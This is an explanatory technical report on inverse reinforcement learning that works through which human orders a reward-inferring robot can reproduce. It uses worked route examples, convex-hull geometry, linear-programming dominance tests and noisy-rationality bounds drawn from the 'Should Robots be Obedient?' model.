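# Which human choices an inverse reinforcement learning agent can reproduce

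## What does an inverse reinforcement learning agent do with a human choice?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing an agent might do, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In IRL, the learner is given the behaviour and has to work out the reward function. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the task as finding the reward function that best explains an expert's behaviour, where "expert" means only the person or machine being observed.

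Arora and Doshi credit the computer scientist Stuart Russell with introducing IRL in a 1998 paper. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) identifies which reward functions make a given behaviour optimal and gives three algorithms for choosing among them. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents a method that uses IRL to learn tasks from demonstrations. Control theorists had studied a closely related problem, inverse optimal control, since the 1960s.

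Inverse reinforcement learning is appealing because people can often demonstrate a task without being able to say what they are optimising. Abbeel and Ng give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane and many other factors. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could give each factor the right weight.

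### Three routes, two features

For example, a household robot might have to carry a tray of glasses from the kitchen to the study. It can go down the hall, through the living room or round by the garden. Each route is an action, and the three together are the menu. The robot describes each action *a* by a list of numbers called a feature vector, written φ(*a*). This example uses two numbers, the minutes the route takes and the noise the robot makes near a sleeping baby, rated from 0 to 5. The hall is quick but runs past the nursery door.

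A linear reward is a weighted sum of the features. With θ for the list of weights, the reward of a route is

θ·φ(*a*) = θ₁ × minutes + θ₂ × noise.

Both weights will normally be negative because people dislike delay and noise. The table gives the reward of each route under three weightings.

| Route | Minutes | Noise | θ = (−3, −1) | θ = (−1, −1) | θ = (−1, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1 | 4 | **−7** | −5 | −13 |
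| Living room | 2 | 2 | −8 | **−4** | −8 |
| Garden | 4 | 1 | −13 | −5 | **−7** |

Someone in a hurry (first column) should want the hall, and someone anxious about the baby (last column) should want the garden. If both weights are negative, the garden is best when a unit of noise counts more than twice as much as a minute, the hall is best when it counts less than half as much, and the living room is best in between. The agent's reward class is the set of all weightings it can consider.

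Real systems use longer lists of features. Arora and Doshi describe a model helicopter that learned aerobatics from an expert operator whose preferences covered 24 features.

When actions have later effects, for instance if a noisy trip today means a fretful baby tomorrow, one compares policies by adding up their rewards over time. A policy is a rule that gives, for every situation, either a single action or a probability for each action. Later rewards are usually discounted, so a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward tomorrow counts for 0.9 as much as the same reward today, and a reward the day after counts for 0.81 as much. If the reward is linear in the features, a policy's average discounted reward is the dot product of θ and the policy's average discounted total of each feature. Abbeel and Ng call those feature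 totals the policy's feature expectations. For a single errand with no later effects, the total reward is just θ·φ(*a*).

### Estimate, then act

Suppose the person says "take the garden". An IRL agent first uses this order and any earlier ones to estimate θ, and this estimate is written θ̂. It then computes θ̂·φ(*a*) for every action on the menu and takes the action with the highest value.

The agent uses the person's order only in the first step, so if it then takes the garden, it does so because the garden ranked highest in its own calculation.

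The first step has no unique answer. Every weighting that penalises noise more than twice as heavily as minutes explains the order for the garden equally well, and so does the degenerate θ of zero, under which all routes tie. Ng and Russell treated this ambiguity as a key difficulty of the subject, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that it persists even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. On the original menu the ambiguity does little harm, because any θ̂ that puts the garden strictly first will return the garden. On a new menu it can matter a lot. Suppose tomorrow's choice is between the living room and a silent nine-minute detour through the basement. An agent that settled on (−1, −3) will take the living room, which scores −8 against the basement's −9. An agent that settled on (−1, −5) will take the basement, which scores −9 against the living room's −12, even though both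 estimates fit the original order.

A simpler agent would copy the person's choices without inferring a reward function. It would record that the person chose the garden on this menu, and do the same next time. Machine learning researchers call this imitation learning or behavioural cloning. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that it does not require assuming that the person's actions are optimal. The agent will always reproduce the person's choice on a familiar menu, but it runs into trouble on menus it has not seen.

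Abbeel and Ng compared IRL with copying on a grid of 128 by 128 cells with hidden rewards. Their copying agent repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen the expert act, and moved at random elsewhere. The IRL agent came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the copying agent needed. A learned reward function is also easier to reuse for a new goal. On a road map, a table of rewards needs one entry for each turn at each road segment, while a table of copied decisions needs that many entries for each possible destination.

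An IRL agent is not guaranteed to act as the person acted. Abbeel and Ng prove that their algorithm finds a policy that does nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward function, but that policy may take different actions from the expert's. The ways to judge an IRL method that Arora and Doshi list include both the loss in value compared with the expert and the percentage of the expert's recorded actions that the learned policy reproduces. A policy can do well on either measure and badly on the other. If the learned policy and the expert's are both optimal, the loss is zero however much their actions differ, while a policy that reproduces nearly all of the expert's actions can still fail at the task because of a mismatch in one crucial situation.

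*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes reward functions learned from users' trips over a road network with some 200 million states, using features such as predicted travel time, distance, surface condition and road type. The best worldwide model chose exactly the route the driver took in 49.6% of trips, against 38.9% for a baseline that went by travel time. Other reward functions might still explain the remaining trips. The system learns one reward function per region, shared by everyone who drives there, and a shared function cannot reproduce both choices when two people take different routes between the same two points.

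### A robot that receives orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) presents a model that makes it easy to study the gap between a human's choice and the agent's response. In the model, a human supervises a robot, meaning any autonomous system. They share a reward function that is linear in the features, with weights θ. Only the human knows θ, so the robot has to learn about it from the human's orders, which are sometimes not the best ones.

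In each round, the robot and the human face a situation with a menu of possible actions, and the human orders one of them. The robot sees the order, remembers all earlier situations and orders, and carries out whichever action it selects. It observes neither θ nor the reward, so the human's orders are its only evidence about them.

In the general version of the model, the robot's action can change the next situation. For most of the paper, Milli and colleagues instead analyse a repeated game in which each situation is independent of what came before. Every day brings a new errand with new routes, yesterday's choice doesn't affect which routes are available today, and only θ stays the same. The robot therefore has no reason to plan ahead or to try an action just to gain information, so it only needs the two steps above: estimate θ, then take the action with the highest θ̂·φ(*a*).

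"Should Robots Be Obedient?" uses a blindly obedient robot, which follows the human's latest order, as a comparison. This robot resembles an agent that only copies human choices, except that it receives a new order for every set of options and so always has something to copy. The paper defines obedience as the probability that a robot carries out an order, so the blindly obedient robot scores 1 by definition. That score isn't always desirable. A self-driving car should yield when its owner takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but it should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

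### Two models of the human

What the robot can learn from an order depends on what it assumes about the person who gave it. Milli and colleagues use two such assumptions.

A perfectly rational human always orders the action with the highest θ·φ(*a*). If such a person orders the garden route, the agent can rule out every θ under which another route is better.

A noisily rational human picks each action with probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(*a*)/β), where β sets the amount of noise, so better actions are more likely. Suppose the person's true weights are (−1, −3), so that the garden is worth −7, the living room −8 and the hall −13. With β = 1, the person orders the garden 73% of the time, the living room 27% and the hall about 0.2%. With β = 10, the split is 41%, 37% and 22%. As β falls towards zero, the person becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows without limit, the orders become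 random. People in this model make small mistakes more often than serious ones, which is a large part of its appeal.

Economists derived the same formula in a different way, and they interpret it differently. Rawat and Rust explain that in the economic tradition, choices appear random because the chooser can see things the observer cannot. Under that interpretation, the 27% are not mistakes. The chooser may have seen that it was raining in the garden, for example. The formula can't be used to distinguish between the two interpretations, though the difference matters when a robot is deciding whether to override an order.

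### Three estimates of θ

Many weightings are compatible with a noisy order, some more than others, but the robot has to choose one before it can act. Milli and colleagues consider three ways of choosing.

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the θ under which the observed orders are most probable. It does not use the robot's prior beliefs. When β is 1, it is equivalent to maximum entropy IRL, a widely used method.

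To compute the maximum a posteriori estimate, the robot starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each θ before the robot has received any orders. The robot then updates these probabilities using the orders and picks the most probable θ.

The posterior mean is the average of all the candidates, each weighted by its updated probability. Milli and colleagues show that this is the best estimate to act on if the robot's prior and its model of the human are correct. When the reward is linear, the expected reward of an action is φ(*a*) times the expected value of θ, so the robot maximises expected reward by choosing the best action for the mean θ. Calculating the mean takes more computation than the other options, and in complex environments it can take too much to be practical.

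The three estimates can disagree about the same order. Suppose the robot considers only the three weightings in the table and starts with 80% probability on (−1, −1) and 10% on each of the others. The person, noisily rational with β = 1, orders it to go through the garden. That order has a probability of 73% under (−1, −3), 21% under (−1, −1), and about 0.2% under (−3, −1). The maximum-likelihood estimate is (−1, −3), so a robot that uses it goes through the garden. But after the update, (−1, −1) has 70% of the probability and (−1, −3) has only 30%. The maximum a posteriori estimate is therefore (−1, −1), and a robot that uses it goes through the living room. The posterior mean is roughly (−1, −1.6), which scores the living room at −5.2 and the garden at −5.6, so a robot that uses it also goes through the living room, even though both robots have learned from the order.

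If the person orders the garden a second time from the same menu, the probability of (−1, −3) rises to about 60%, and all three robots take the garden. The disobedience came from the prior, which further evidence can outweigh. But the second step can only return an action that some θ in the reward class puts first, as Milli and colleagues state in the first lemma of their paper. If no θ puts an action first, repeating the order will not make the second step return it.

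## When can a reward function make an action the best one?

Milli and colleagues call an order undominated if some θ in the reward class makes the ordered action optimal. An IRL agent can carry out only undominated orders.

The agent always takes the action with the highest θ̂·φ(*a*), so if it carries out an order *o*, θ̂ is a weighting that makes *o* optimal. This means *o* is undominated. Therefore, if no weighting makes *o* optimal, no estimate can lead the agent to carry it out, regardless of how the agent computed θ̂ or why the human wanted *o*. The same argument holds for nonlinear rewards.

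The proof requires θ̂ to belong to the reward class, but a posterior mean may not belong to it. Suppose the household robot considers only two weightings, (−3, −1) and (−1, −3), and assigns them equal probability. The hall is best under (−3, −1) and the garden is best under (−1, −3). The average is (−2, −2), under which the hall and the garden score −10 each and the living room scores −8. The robot therefore chooses the living room, which is not best under either weighting. This cannot happen if the class contains every average of its members, as it does when θ can be any vector.

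A robot may still not carry out an undominated order, as happened with the order for the garden when the robot's prior favoured (−1, −1). Milli and colleagues state more generally, in a later theorem, that a robot using the maximum a posteriori estimate or the posterior mean may fail to follow an undominated first order. The lemma therefore gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for obedience.

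### Three actions in a row

Milli and colleagues illustrate the lemma with three actions whose feature vectors are

φ(*a*₁) = (−1, −1), φ(*a*₂) = (0, 0), φ(*a*₃) = (1, 1),

and they let θ be any pair of numbers. Write *s* for θ₁ + θ₂. The rewards of the three actions are then −*s*, 0 and *s*. If *s* is positive, *a*₃ is best, and if *s* is negative, *a*₁ is best. Milli and colleagues conclude that no θ makes *a*₂ optimal, and that the robot will never follow an order for it.

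That is true only if "optimal" means better than every other action. When *s* is zero, all three actions tie, so none is better than *a*₂. This happens at θ = (0, 0) and at θ = (1, −1). The latter weighting is an ordinary preference, in which the person likes the first feature and dislikes the second equally strongly. In their Theorem 2, on the robot's long-run performance, Milli and colleagues assume that a robot with several optimal actions picks the one the human ordered, if it is among them. A robot that followed this rule and estimated θ as (1, −1) would carry out *a*₂ if the human ordered it.

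The lemma therefore needs either a unique best action or an explicit rule for ties. If ties are broken in favor of the human's choice and the class includes θ = 0, the lemma excludes nothing, because the zero reward makes every action on every menu optimal. The same problem arises in inverse optimization, the branch of operations research that infers a decision-maker's objective from observed decisions. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (2023) excludes θ = 0 from its search because the zero vector does not distinguish between responses. Excluding zero isn't enough for the three actions in a row, because (1, −1) and all its multiples produce the same tie.

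Exact ties may be too rare to matter. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) gives some support for this. It proves that when a decision-maker optimises a linear objective over a bounded region with flat sides, the best choice is unique with probability one if the objective's weights are drawn from a distribution with a density. In the example above, ties occur only on the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 0, and a θ drawn from such a distribution has zero probability of landing on it.

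But the agent computes its estimate from orders, and that estimate can fall exactly on the line. If the agent assumes a noisily rational human, the probability of an order for *a*₂ is 1/(1 + e^(*s*/β) + e^(−*s*/β)), which is highest when *s* = 0. After one order for *a*₂, every maximum-likelihood estimate therefore makes the actions tie exactly, and the agent's next move depends only on how it breaks ties.

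The problem goes away if an action counts as best only when it is strictly better than every alternative on its menu. An action is then dominated if no θ in the reward class makes it best.

### Inside and outside the convex hull

When the reward is linear, one can find the dominated actions geometrically. Each action is a point whose coordinates are its features. A mixture of actions is a weighted average of their points, with non-negative weights that sum to one. The convex hull is the set of all such mixtures. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

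If θ can be any vector, an action *o* is uniquely best for some θ exactly when φ(*o*) lies outside the convex hull of the other actions' feature vectors.

Suppose first that φ(*o*) lies inside that hull. Then φ(*o*) = Σ λₐφ(*a*), where the sum runs over the other actions and the λₐ are the weights of the mixture. Taking the dot product with any θ gives

θ·φ(*o*) = Σ λₐ θ·φ(*a*).

The reward of *o* is an average of the other actions' rewards. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so for any θ, some other action has a reward at least as high as that of *o*.

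Suppose φ(*o*) lies outside the hull. Let *p* be the point of the hull nearest to φ(*o*), and set θ = φ(*o*) − *p*, the arrow from *p* to φ(*o*). No point of the hull lies further along this arrow than *p*. If one did, a small step from *p* towards it would stay in the hull and come closer to φ(*o*), so *p* would not be the nearest point. Every alternative therefore scores at most θ·*p*. The order scores θ·φ(*o*) = θ·*p* + |θ|², which is strictly more. The hyperplane through *p* at right angles to θ separates φ(*o*) from the rest of the menu.

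To apply this to the tray of glasses, add a fourth route through the porch, which takes 3 minutes and has a noise rating of 1.8. It looks like a sensible compromise between the living room (2 minutes, noise 2) and the garden (4 minutes, noise 1), and no other route is at least as good on both counts. Yet its features are exactly those of a mixture of 20% hall, 20% living room and 60% garden:

- minutes: 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3
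- noise: 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8

The porch is therefore never better than all three other routes, whatever the person's preferences about time and noise. Small changes in its noise rating alter this result.

| Noise on the porch | Position in the hull of all four routes | When the porch is best |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Vertex | Uniquely best at θ = (−1, −2), for example, where it scores −5.8 and its nearest rivals −6 |
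| 1.5 | On the edge between living room and garden, not a vertex | Best at θ = (−1, −2), but tied with both of them at −6 |
| 1.8 | Interior | Only at θ = 0, where everything ties |

The same pattern holds on any finite menu of actions with different feature vectors. A vertex is uniquely best for some θ. A boundary point that is not a vertex can be best, but only in a tie with the vertices of the face it lies on. An interior point is best only if the agent is indifferent among all the actions on the menu. To see why, suppose φ(*o*) is an interior point and some θ ranks *o* best and strictly above another action *a*. Because φ(*o*) is in the interior, the line from φ(*a*) to φ(*o*) can continue a little past φ(*o*) and stay in the hull. The reward rises from φ(*a*) to φ(*o*), so it keeps rising beyond φ(*o*), and some mixture of actions scores more than *o*. At least one action in that mixture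 must then score more than *o*, which contradicts the assumption that *o* is best.

Strictly speaking, these statements concern the relative boundary and relative interior, which are defined within the smallest flat space that contains the hull. The hull of the points (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) is a line segment. A segment has no interior in the plane, but its midpoint, (0, 0), is in its relative interior, so *a*₂ can be best only when all three actions tie. The weighting (1, −1) produces this tie because it is perpendicular to the segment. The four routes span an area of the plane, so only the zero weighting makes them all tie.

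An interior choice can be very nearly optimal. If the porch had a noise rating of 1.55, it would score −6.1 at θ = (−1, −2), only 0.1 behind the living room and the garden, but it would still be dominated. In the classical inverse problem, the possible choices fill a whole region, and there is no solution if the observed choice is an interior point, however close it is to the boundary. *Inverse Optimization* (2015) describes this as the problem's main undesirable property.

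When the chosen option is a vertex, many weightings make it optimal, so the choice does not reveal which one the person has. Ahmadi and colleagues show that these weightings form a cone, that the vertex is uniquely optimal for weightings in the cone's interior, and that watching the person make the same decision again does not narrow the cone. On the original menu of three routes, the garden route's cone even contains (1, −1), which describes someone who enjoys a longer walk and dislikes noise.

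The same geometric limit also applies outside IRL. A language model chooses its next token (a word or part of a word) by computing a vector from the preceding text and taking its dot product with a stored vector for each token. The stored vectors correspond to the feature vectors, and the computed vector corresponds to θ. If one token's vector lies in the interior of the hull of the others, the model can never rank that token first. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, looked for such tokens in 7 language models and 143 translation models. They found some in 13 of the translation models, and most of these were rare or noisy tokens. The models' vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so far fewer of them lie inside the hull than would in two dimensions.

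### Testing an order with a linear program

With more than three features, nobody can find the dominated actions by looking at a drawing. A linear program can do it instead. This is a problem in which one maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, and standard software solves it. For an order *o*, the program is:

maximise *t*
subject to θ·(φ(*o*) − φ(*a*)) ≥ *t* for every alternative *a*,
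and −1 ≤ θᵢ ≤ 1 for every feature *i*.

The number *t* is the margin by which *o* beats its closest rival. Setting θ = 0 and *t* = 0 always satisfies the constraints, so the maximum is never negative. If it is positive, the program returns a θ under which *o* is uniquely best, and if it is zero, *o* is dominated. Without the limits on θ, a positive *t* could grow without bound, because doubling θ doubles every margin. The limits don't affect whether *o* can be uniquely best, since multiplying θ by a positive number leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

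The living room's best margin on the original menu is 1, at θ = (−1, −1), where the living room scores −4 and the other routes score −5. The porch's best margin is 0 when its noise rating is 1.8.

Every linear program has a companion, called its dual, whose solution proves that no better answer to the original exists. Here the dual attaches a weight λₐ to each alternative, with the weights non-negative and summing to one. Multiply each constraint by its weight and add them up:

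θ·(φ(*o*) − Σ λₐφ(*a*)) ≥ *t*.

If the mixture has the same features as *o*, the left-hand side is zero for every θ, so *t* cannot be positive. For Milli and colleagues' middle action, the two constraints are θ₁ + θ₂ ≥ *t* and −(θ₁ + θ₂) ≥ *t*. Adding half of each gives 0 ≥ *t*, and the corresponding mixture is half *a*₁ and half *a*₃. For the porch, the dual returns the weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. So when an order fails the test, the program also returns the mixture that makes it fail, and anyone can check the arithmetic by hand.

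When the order passes, the solution to the dual is the mixture whose features are closest to the order's, measured by the sum of the absolute differences across features. This distance equals the best margin. The living room is at (2, 2), and an equal mixture of hall and garden is at (2.5, 2.5). They differ by 0.5 on each feature, so the margin is 1.

Researchers who study planning under uncertainty have long used almost the same program to discard useless plans. In their problems, an agent does not know which state the world is in, so it assigns a probability to each. A plan's expected value is the sum of its values in each state, weighted by these probabilities. The agent can discard a plan if no set of probabilities makes it better than all its alternatives. In *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014) set out the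 program with non-negative weights that sum to one, and explain that the solution of the dual is the mixture of plans that dominates the discarded one. *Incremental Pruning* (2013) calls the region of probabilities where a plan beats all the others its witness region, because any point in it shows that the plan is needed.

A quicker test compares each plan with one alternative at a time. *Region-Based Incremental Pruning for POMDPs* (2012) notes that this test misses some dominated plans, while the linear program finds all of them. Speed can matter when the menu is very large. Grivas and colleagues found an exact linear program slow with more than about 1,000 tokens, so they first ran a quick search that cleared most of the vocabulary, then used the exact test on the rest.

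### Fixing the signs of the weights

So far, θ could take either sign, so the agent could infer that the person likes or dislikes any feature. Suppose now that both features in Milli and colleagues' three-action example are desirable, such as the speed and tidiness of a cleaning job, measured relative to an average of zero. The action (−1, −1) is then the slowest and messiest. It is Pareto-dominated, meaning that some single alternative is at least as good on every desirable feature and better on at least one. But it is still undominated, because under θ = (−1, −1) it scores 2, while the other two actions score 0 and −2.

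If reward weights can be positive or negative, a robot can carry out an order for the slowest, messiest job, but only by inferring that the human dislikes speed, tidiness or both. It may then apply this absurd preference to other menus and choose slow, messy jobs there too. It cannot reproduce an order for the average job unless that job ties with others for the highest reward.

A designer who is sure that people like both features can require the weights θ to be non-negative. Then (1, 1) dominates both (−1, −1) and (0, 0), because it is at least as good as either under every permitted θ and strictly better unless θ is zero.

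The restriction also rules out some choices that look reasonable. *Dominance and Optimality* (Cheng and Börgers, 2023) gives an example with options at (0, 1), (0.4, 0.4) and (1, 0). The compromise, (0.4, 0.4), is better than each extreme on one feature, so neither extreme Pareto-dominates it. But an equal mixture of the extremes is at (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the compromise on both features, so under any non-negative weights other than zero, at least one extreme scores higher than the compromise. If the weights could have any sign, the compromise would be undominated, since under θ = (−1, −1) it scores −0.8 and the extremes score −1. The paper's second example raises the compromise to (0.7, 0.7). It is then uniquely best when the two weights are equal, because it scores 1.4 at θ = (1, 1) and the extremes score 1.

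If weights must be non-negative, an action is uniquely best for some θ exactly when no mixture of the alternatives is at least as good on every feature. Cheng and Börgers prove a more general version. The nearest-point argument still works if we enlarge the hull to include every point that some mixture matches or beats on every feature. The arrow from the nearest point *p* to φ(*o*) then has no negative components, so it gives a permitted θ. If a component were negative, lowering *p* slightly on that feature would produce a point still in the enlarged hull but closer to φ(*o*).

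The only change the linear program needs is to require that the weights θ be non-negative and sum to one. This excludes the zero vector, so the best margin can now be negative. For (0.4, 0.4), the best margin is −0.1, and the dual solution is the half-and-half mixture, which is 0.1 better on each feature.

*Justifiability and Dominance* (Battigalli, 2026) gives an example with an option at (2, 2), which is an even mixture of the options at (4, 1), (1, 4) and (1, 1). No single alternative Pareto-dominates this option, but it is dominated whether or not the weights can be negative. The next table compares it with the earlier examples, treating both features as desirable.

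| Action | Alternatives | Pareto-dominated? | Dominated, free signs? | Dominated, non-negative weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0), (1, 1) | Yes | No | Yes |
| (0, 0) | (−1, −1), (1, 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (0.4, 0.4) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | No | No | Yes |
| (2, 2) | (4, 1), (1, 4), (1, 1) | No | Yes | Yes |

If reward weights can be positive or negative, being dominated and being Pareto-dominated are separate conditions, and neither implies the other. If the weights must be non-negative, every Pareto-dominated action is dominated, but some dominated actions are not Pareto-dominated.

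Restricting the signs can go wrong if the designer is mistaken about what people like. Suppose the designer of the household robot assumes that nobody likes delay or noise, and the menu includes a second garden path that takes 8 minutes and is as quiet as the first. Someone who enjoys the walk might order it. The first path is quicker, so under the designer's assumption it dominates the second, and the robot will take another route. With free signs, θ = (1, −1) makes the second path best. The robot would then reproduce the order, and in this case it would also be right about what the person likes.

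### The same result in game theory

Game theorists know the result for non-negative weights in a slightly different form. A player chooses a strategy without knowing what the opponent will do. A strategy's payoffs against each of the opponent's possible actions correspond to a feature vector, and the player's belief, which assigns a probability to each of those actions, corresponds to θ. A strategy is a best response if it has the highest expected payoff under some belief. David Pearce proved in 1984 that, in a finite game, a strategy is never a best response exactly when some mixture of strategies has a strictly higher payoff against everything the opponent might do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* includes a proof.

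According to *Rationalizability, Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory* (2024), Bernheim independently proved the related theorem about repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies in the same year as Pearce, using a separating hyperplane where Pearce used the minimax theorem for zero-sum games. Battigalli traces the idea behind Pearce's result to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1940s.

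Battigalli's version of the minimax proof considers the gain from switching from a given strategy to a mixture. The strategy is a best response if there is a belief under which no switch gains anything. It is undominated in Pearce's sense if each switch gains nothing against at least one of the opponent's actions. The minimax theorem implies that these two conditions are equivalent. The option at (2, 2) is not a best response under any belief, because the option at (4, 1) has a higher expected payoff if the second outcome has a probability of at most one half, and the option at (1, 4) does if that probability is at least one half.

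Pearce's lemma counts ties as best responses. An option at (0.5, 0.5) beside (1, 0) and (0, 1) matches the half-and-half mixture of the other two, so no mixture is strictly better on both features, and the option ties for best when the weights are equal. An agent that requires a unique best option will never choose it, but an agent that breaks ties in favor of the human's choice may. For the second kind of agent, Pearce's condition is the right one when the weights are non-negative and not all zero.

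Cheng and Börgers also give a reason to care about which actions are uniquely optimal for some θ. Under conditions that linear rewards meet, and provided no two actions have the same features, these actions form the smallest set that always contains a best choice. A designer could therefore delete every dominated action from the robot's menu before the human gives any order, and the robot would still have an optimal action under every θ in its class. An order for a deleted action could then affect the robot only by changing its estimate of θ. If the robot assumes that the human is perfectly rational and always has a single best action in mind, the order cannot change that estimate either, because no θ in the class would have led such a human to give it.

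## What changes if the human is assumed to choose noisily?

A robot that assumes a noisily rational human can learn something even when the human orders a dominated action. The noisy model gives every available action a nonzero probability under every θ, so the robot can treat the order as one of the human's less likely choices and update its estimate of θ as usual.

The agent still won't carry out the order if it assumes the human chooses noisily. Under any θ, the most probable action is the one with the highest θ·φ(*a*), so an action that is never uniquely best is never uniquely the most probable.

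In the earlier example, the porch route has a noise rating of 1.8. If β = 1 and θ can be any vector, the maximum-likelihood estimate after one order for the porch is about (0.73, 0.37). Under these weights the porch has a probability of 28%, the hall and the living room 14% each, and the garden 43%, so the robot goes through the garden. Both weights are positive, so the robot has also inferred that the person enjoys delay and noise. Given other routes, it would choose a long, loud one over a short, quiet one. A designer could rule this out by allowing only weights that are zero or negative. The estimate is then about (0, −0.4), and the garden is still more probable than the porch, at 37% to 27%.

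### How probable can a dominated action be?

The porch's probability of being chosen is at most 28%, whatever the person's weights. The bound behind this figure was derived for this report using only standard steps, and does not come from Milli and colleagues.

Suppose an action *k* has the features of a mixture of the other actions, so that φ(*k*) = Σ λₐφ(*a*). In the noisy model, ln P(*a*) = θ·φ(*a*)/β − ln *Z*, where *Z* is the same for every action on the menu. Averaging this equation over the alternatives with the weights λₐ gives

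ln P(*k*) = Σ λₐ ln P(*a*).

The probability of *k* is therefore the weighted geometric mean of the alternatives' probabilities.

The alternatives have at most 1 − P(*k*) to share among them. For a fixed total, their weighted geometric mean is largest when each one's probability is proportional to its weight λₐ, a fact known as Gibbs' inequality. The mean is then (1 − P(*k*))e^(−*H*), where *H* = −Σ λₐ ln λₐ is the entropy of the mixture, a measure of how evenly it spreads its weight. So P(*k*) ≤ (1 − P(*k*))e^(−*H*), which rearranges to

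P(*k*) ≤ 1/(1 + e^*H*).

Neither θ nor β appears in the cap. It depends only on where *k* lies among the other actions.

| Position of the dominated action | Weights of the mixture | *H* | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to one alternative | 95%, 5% | 0.20 | 45.1% |
| Midpoint of two alternatives | 50%, 50% | 0.69 | 33.3% |
| The porch | 20%, 20%, 60% | 0.95 | 27.9% |
| Centre of nine alternatives | 11.1% each | 2.20 | 10.0% |

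The cap is always below one half, because any genuine mixture has positive entropy. If several mixtures have the features of *k*, the one with the highest entropy gives the lowest cap. For example, the middle action of five evenly spaced in a row is the midpoint of its two neighbours, which limits its probability to one third. It is also an equal mixture of all four other actions, which lowers the limit to one fifth.

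The cap makes it possible to test the noisy model against a person's behaviour. Someone who orders the porch once may have made a mistake. However, if choices on different days are independent, the chance of ordering it on at least nine days out of ten is below 1 in 10,000 under every θ and every β. The noisy model can accommodate an occasional dominated choice, but if a person habitually makes the same one, something is wrong with the model. The features may be incomplete, for instance, or the person may not be trading them off linearly.

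### A choice just off the midpoint

When a dominated action lies exactly halfway between two others, as in Milli and colleagues' example of three actions in a row, the maximum-likelihood estimate makes all three tie. Moving the middle action slightly breaks the tie. Let the features be

φ(*a*₁) = (−1, −1), φ(*a*₂) = (−0.1, −0.1), φ(*a*₃) = (1, 1),

with β = 1, and suppose the human orders *a*₂. Writing *s* for θ₁ + θ₂ as before, the three rewards are −*s*, −0.1*s* and *s*. The probability of *a*₂ is highest at *s* = ½ ln(9/11), which is about −0.10. Under this estimate the probabilities are:

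| Action | Reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ | 0.100 | 36.6% |
| *a*₂ (ordered) | 0.010 | 33.4% |
| *a*₃ | −0.100 | 29.9% |

The human orders the middle action, which is a mixture of 55% *a*₁ and 45% *a*₃. If the human chooses noisily, no θ can give that order a probability above 33.4%. The estimated θ reaches this maximum, so no other θ explains the order better. The agent still takes *a*₁, because *a*₁ has the highest reward under the estimated θ.

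Repeating the order doesn't help, because a hundred orders for *a*₂ multiply the log-likelihood by a hundred and leave its maximum where it was. In the earlier example, the robot ignored an order for the garden because of a strong prior, which a second order was enough to outweigh. Here the problem comes from the menu, which further evidence doesn't change.

The agent's response is also very sensitive to the chosen action's features. Changing the features of *a*₂ slightly, to (0.1, 0.1), would reverse the result, and the agent would take *a*₃, at the other end of the menu.

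### Matching averages rather than choices

The maximum-likelihood estimate behaves this way because fitting the noisy model amounts to matching average features. The slope of the log-likelihood of an order *o* with respect to θ is

(φ(*o*) − Σ P(*a*)φ(*a*))/β,

where the sum runs over the whole menu. At a maximum the slope is zero, so the features that the model predicts on average must equal the features of the order. If there are many orders, the same condition holds for the totals over all of them.

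With β = 1, this is maximum entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. The name comes from another way to derive the same model. Among all action probabilities that reproduce the observed average features, the method picks those with the greatest entropy, and so adds as little as possible beyond those averages.

In the last example, the human ordered an action with a feature value of −0.1. The fitted model predicts an average of 0.366 × (−1) + 0.334 × (−0.1) + 0.299 × 1, which is also −0.1 up to rounding. The model therefore matches the human's feature value exactly, but it gives the action the human ordered only a one-third chance.

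Different habits can also lead to the same estimate. Suppose two people face the same four routes every day. One always orders the porch, while the other orders the hall on 20% of days, the living room on 20% and the garden on 60%. Their average features are the same, 3 minutes and a noise rating of 1.8. On a fixed menu, the likelihood depends on the orders only through this average, so the robot computes the same θ̂ for both people, even though the second never orders the porch.

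The robot's behavior then matches neither average. If it drew its action at random from the fitted probabilities, its routes would average 3 minutes and a noise level of 1.8. But an IRL agent takes the best action under its estimate, so it goes through the garden every day and averages 4 minutes and a noise level of 1. The model's predictions match the feature averages, but the behavior of an agent that always takes the most probable action need not.

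### Will the agent follow a first order?

In Theorem 4, Milli and colleagues prove what each of the three estimates guarantees for the first order from a noisily rational human.

If the order is undominated, some weighting θ* makes it uniquely best, and no maximum-likelihood estimate exists. Multiplying θ* by ever larger numbers pushes the order's probability towards 1 without reaching it, so another θ always fits better. The estimate does exist for an order in the interior of the hull, such as the porch, because a finite θ reaches the cap.

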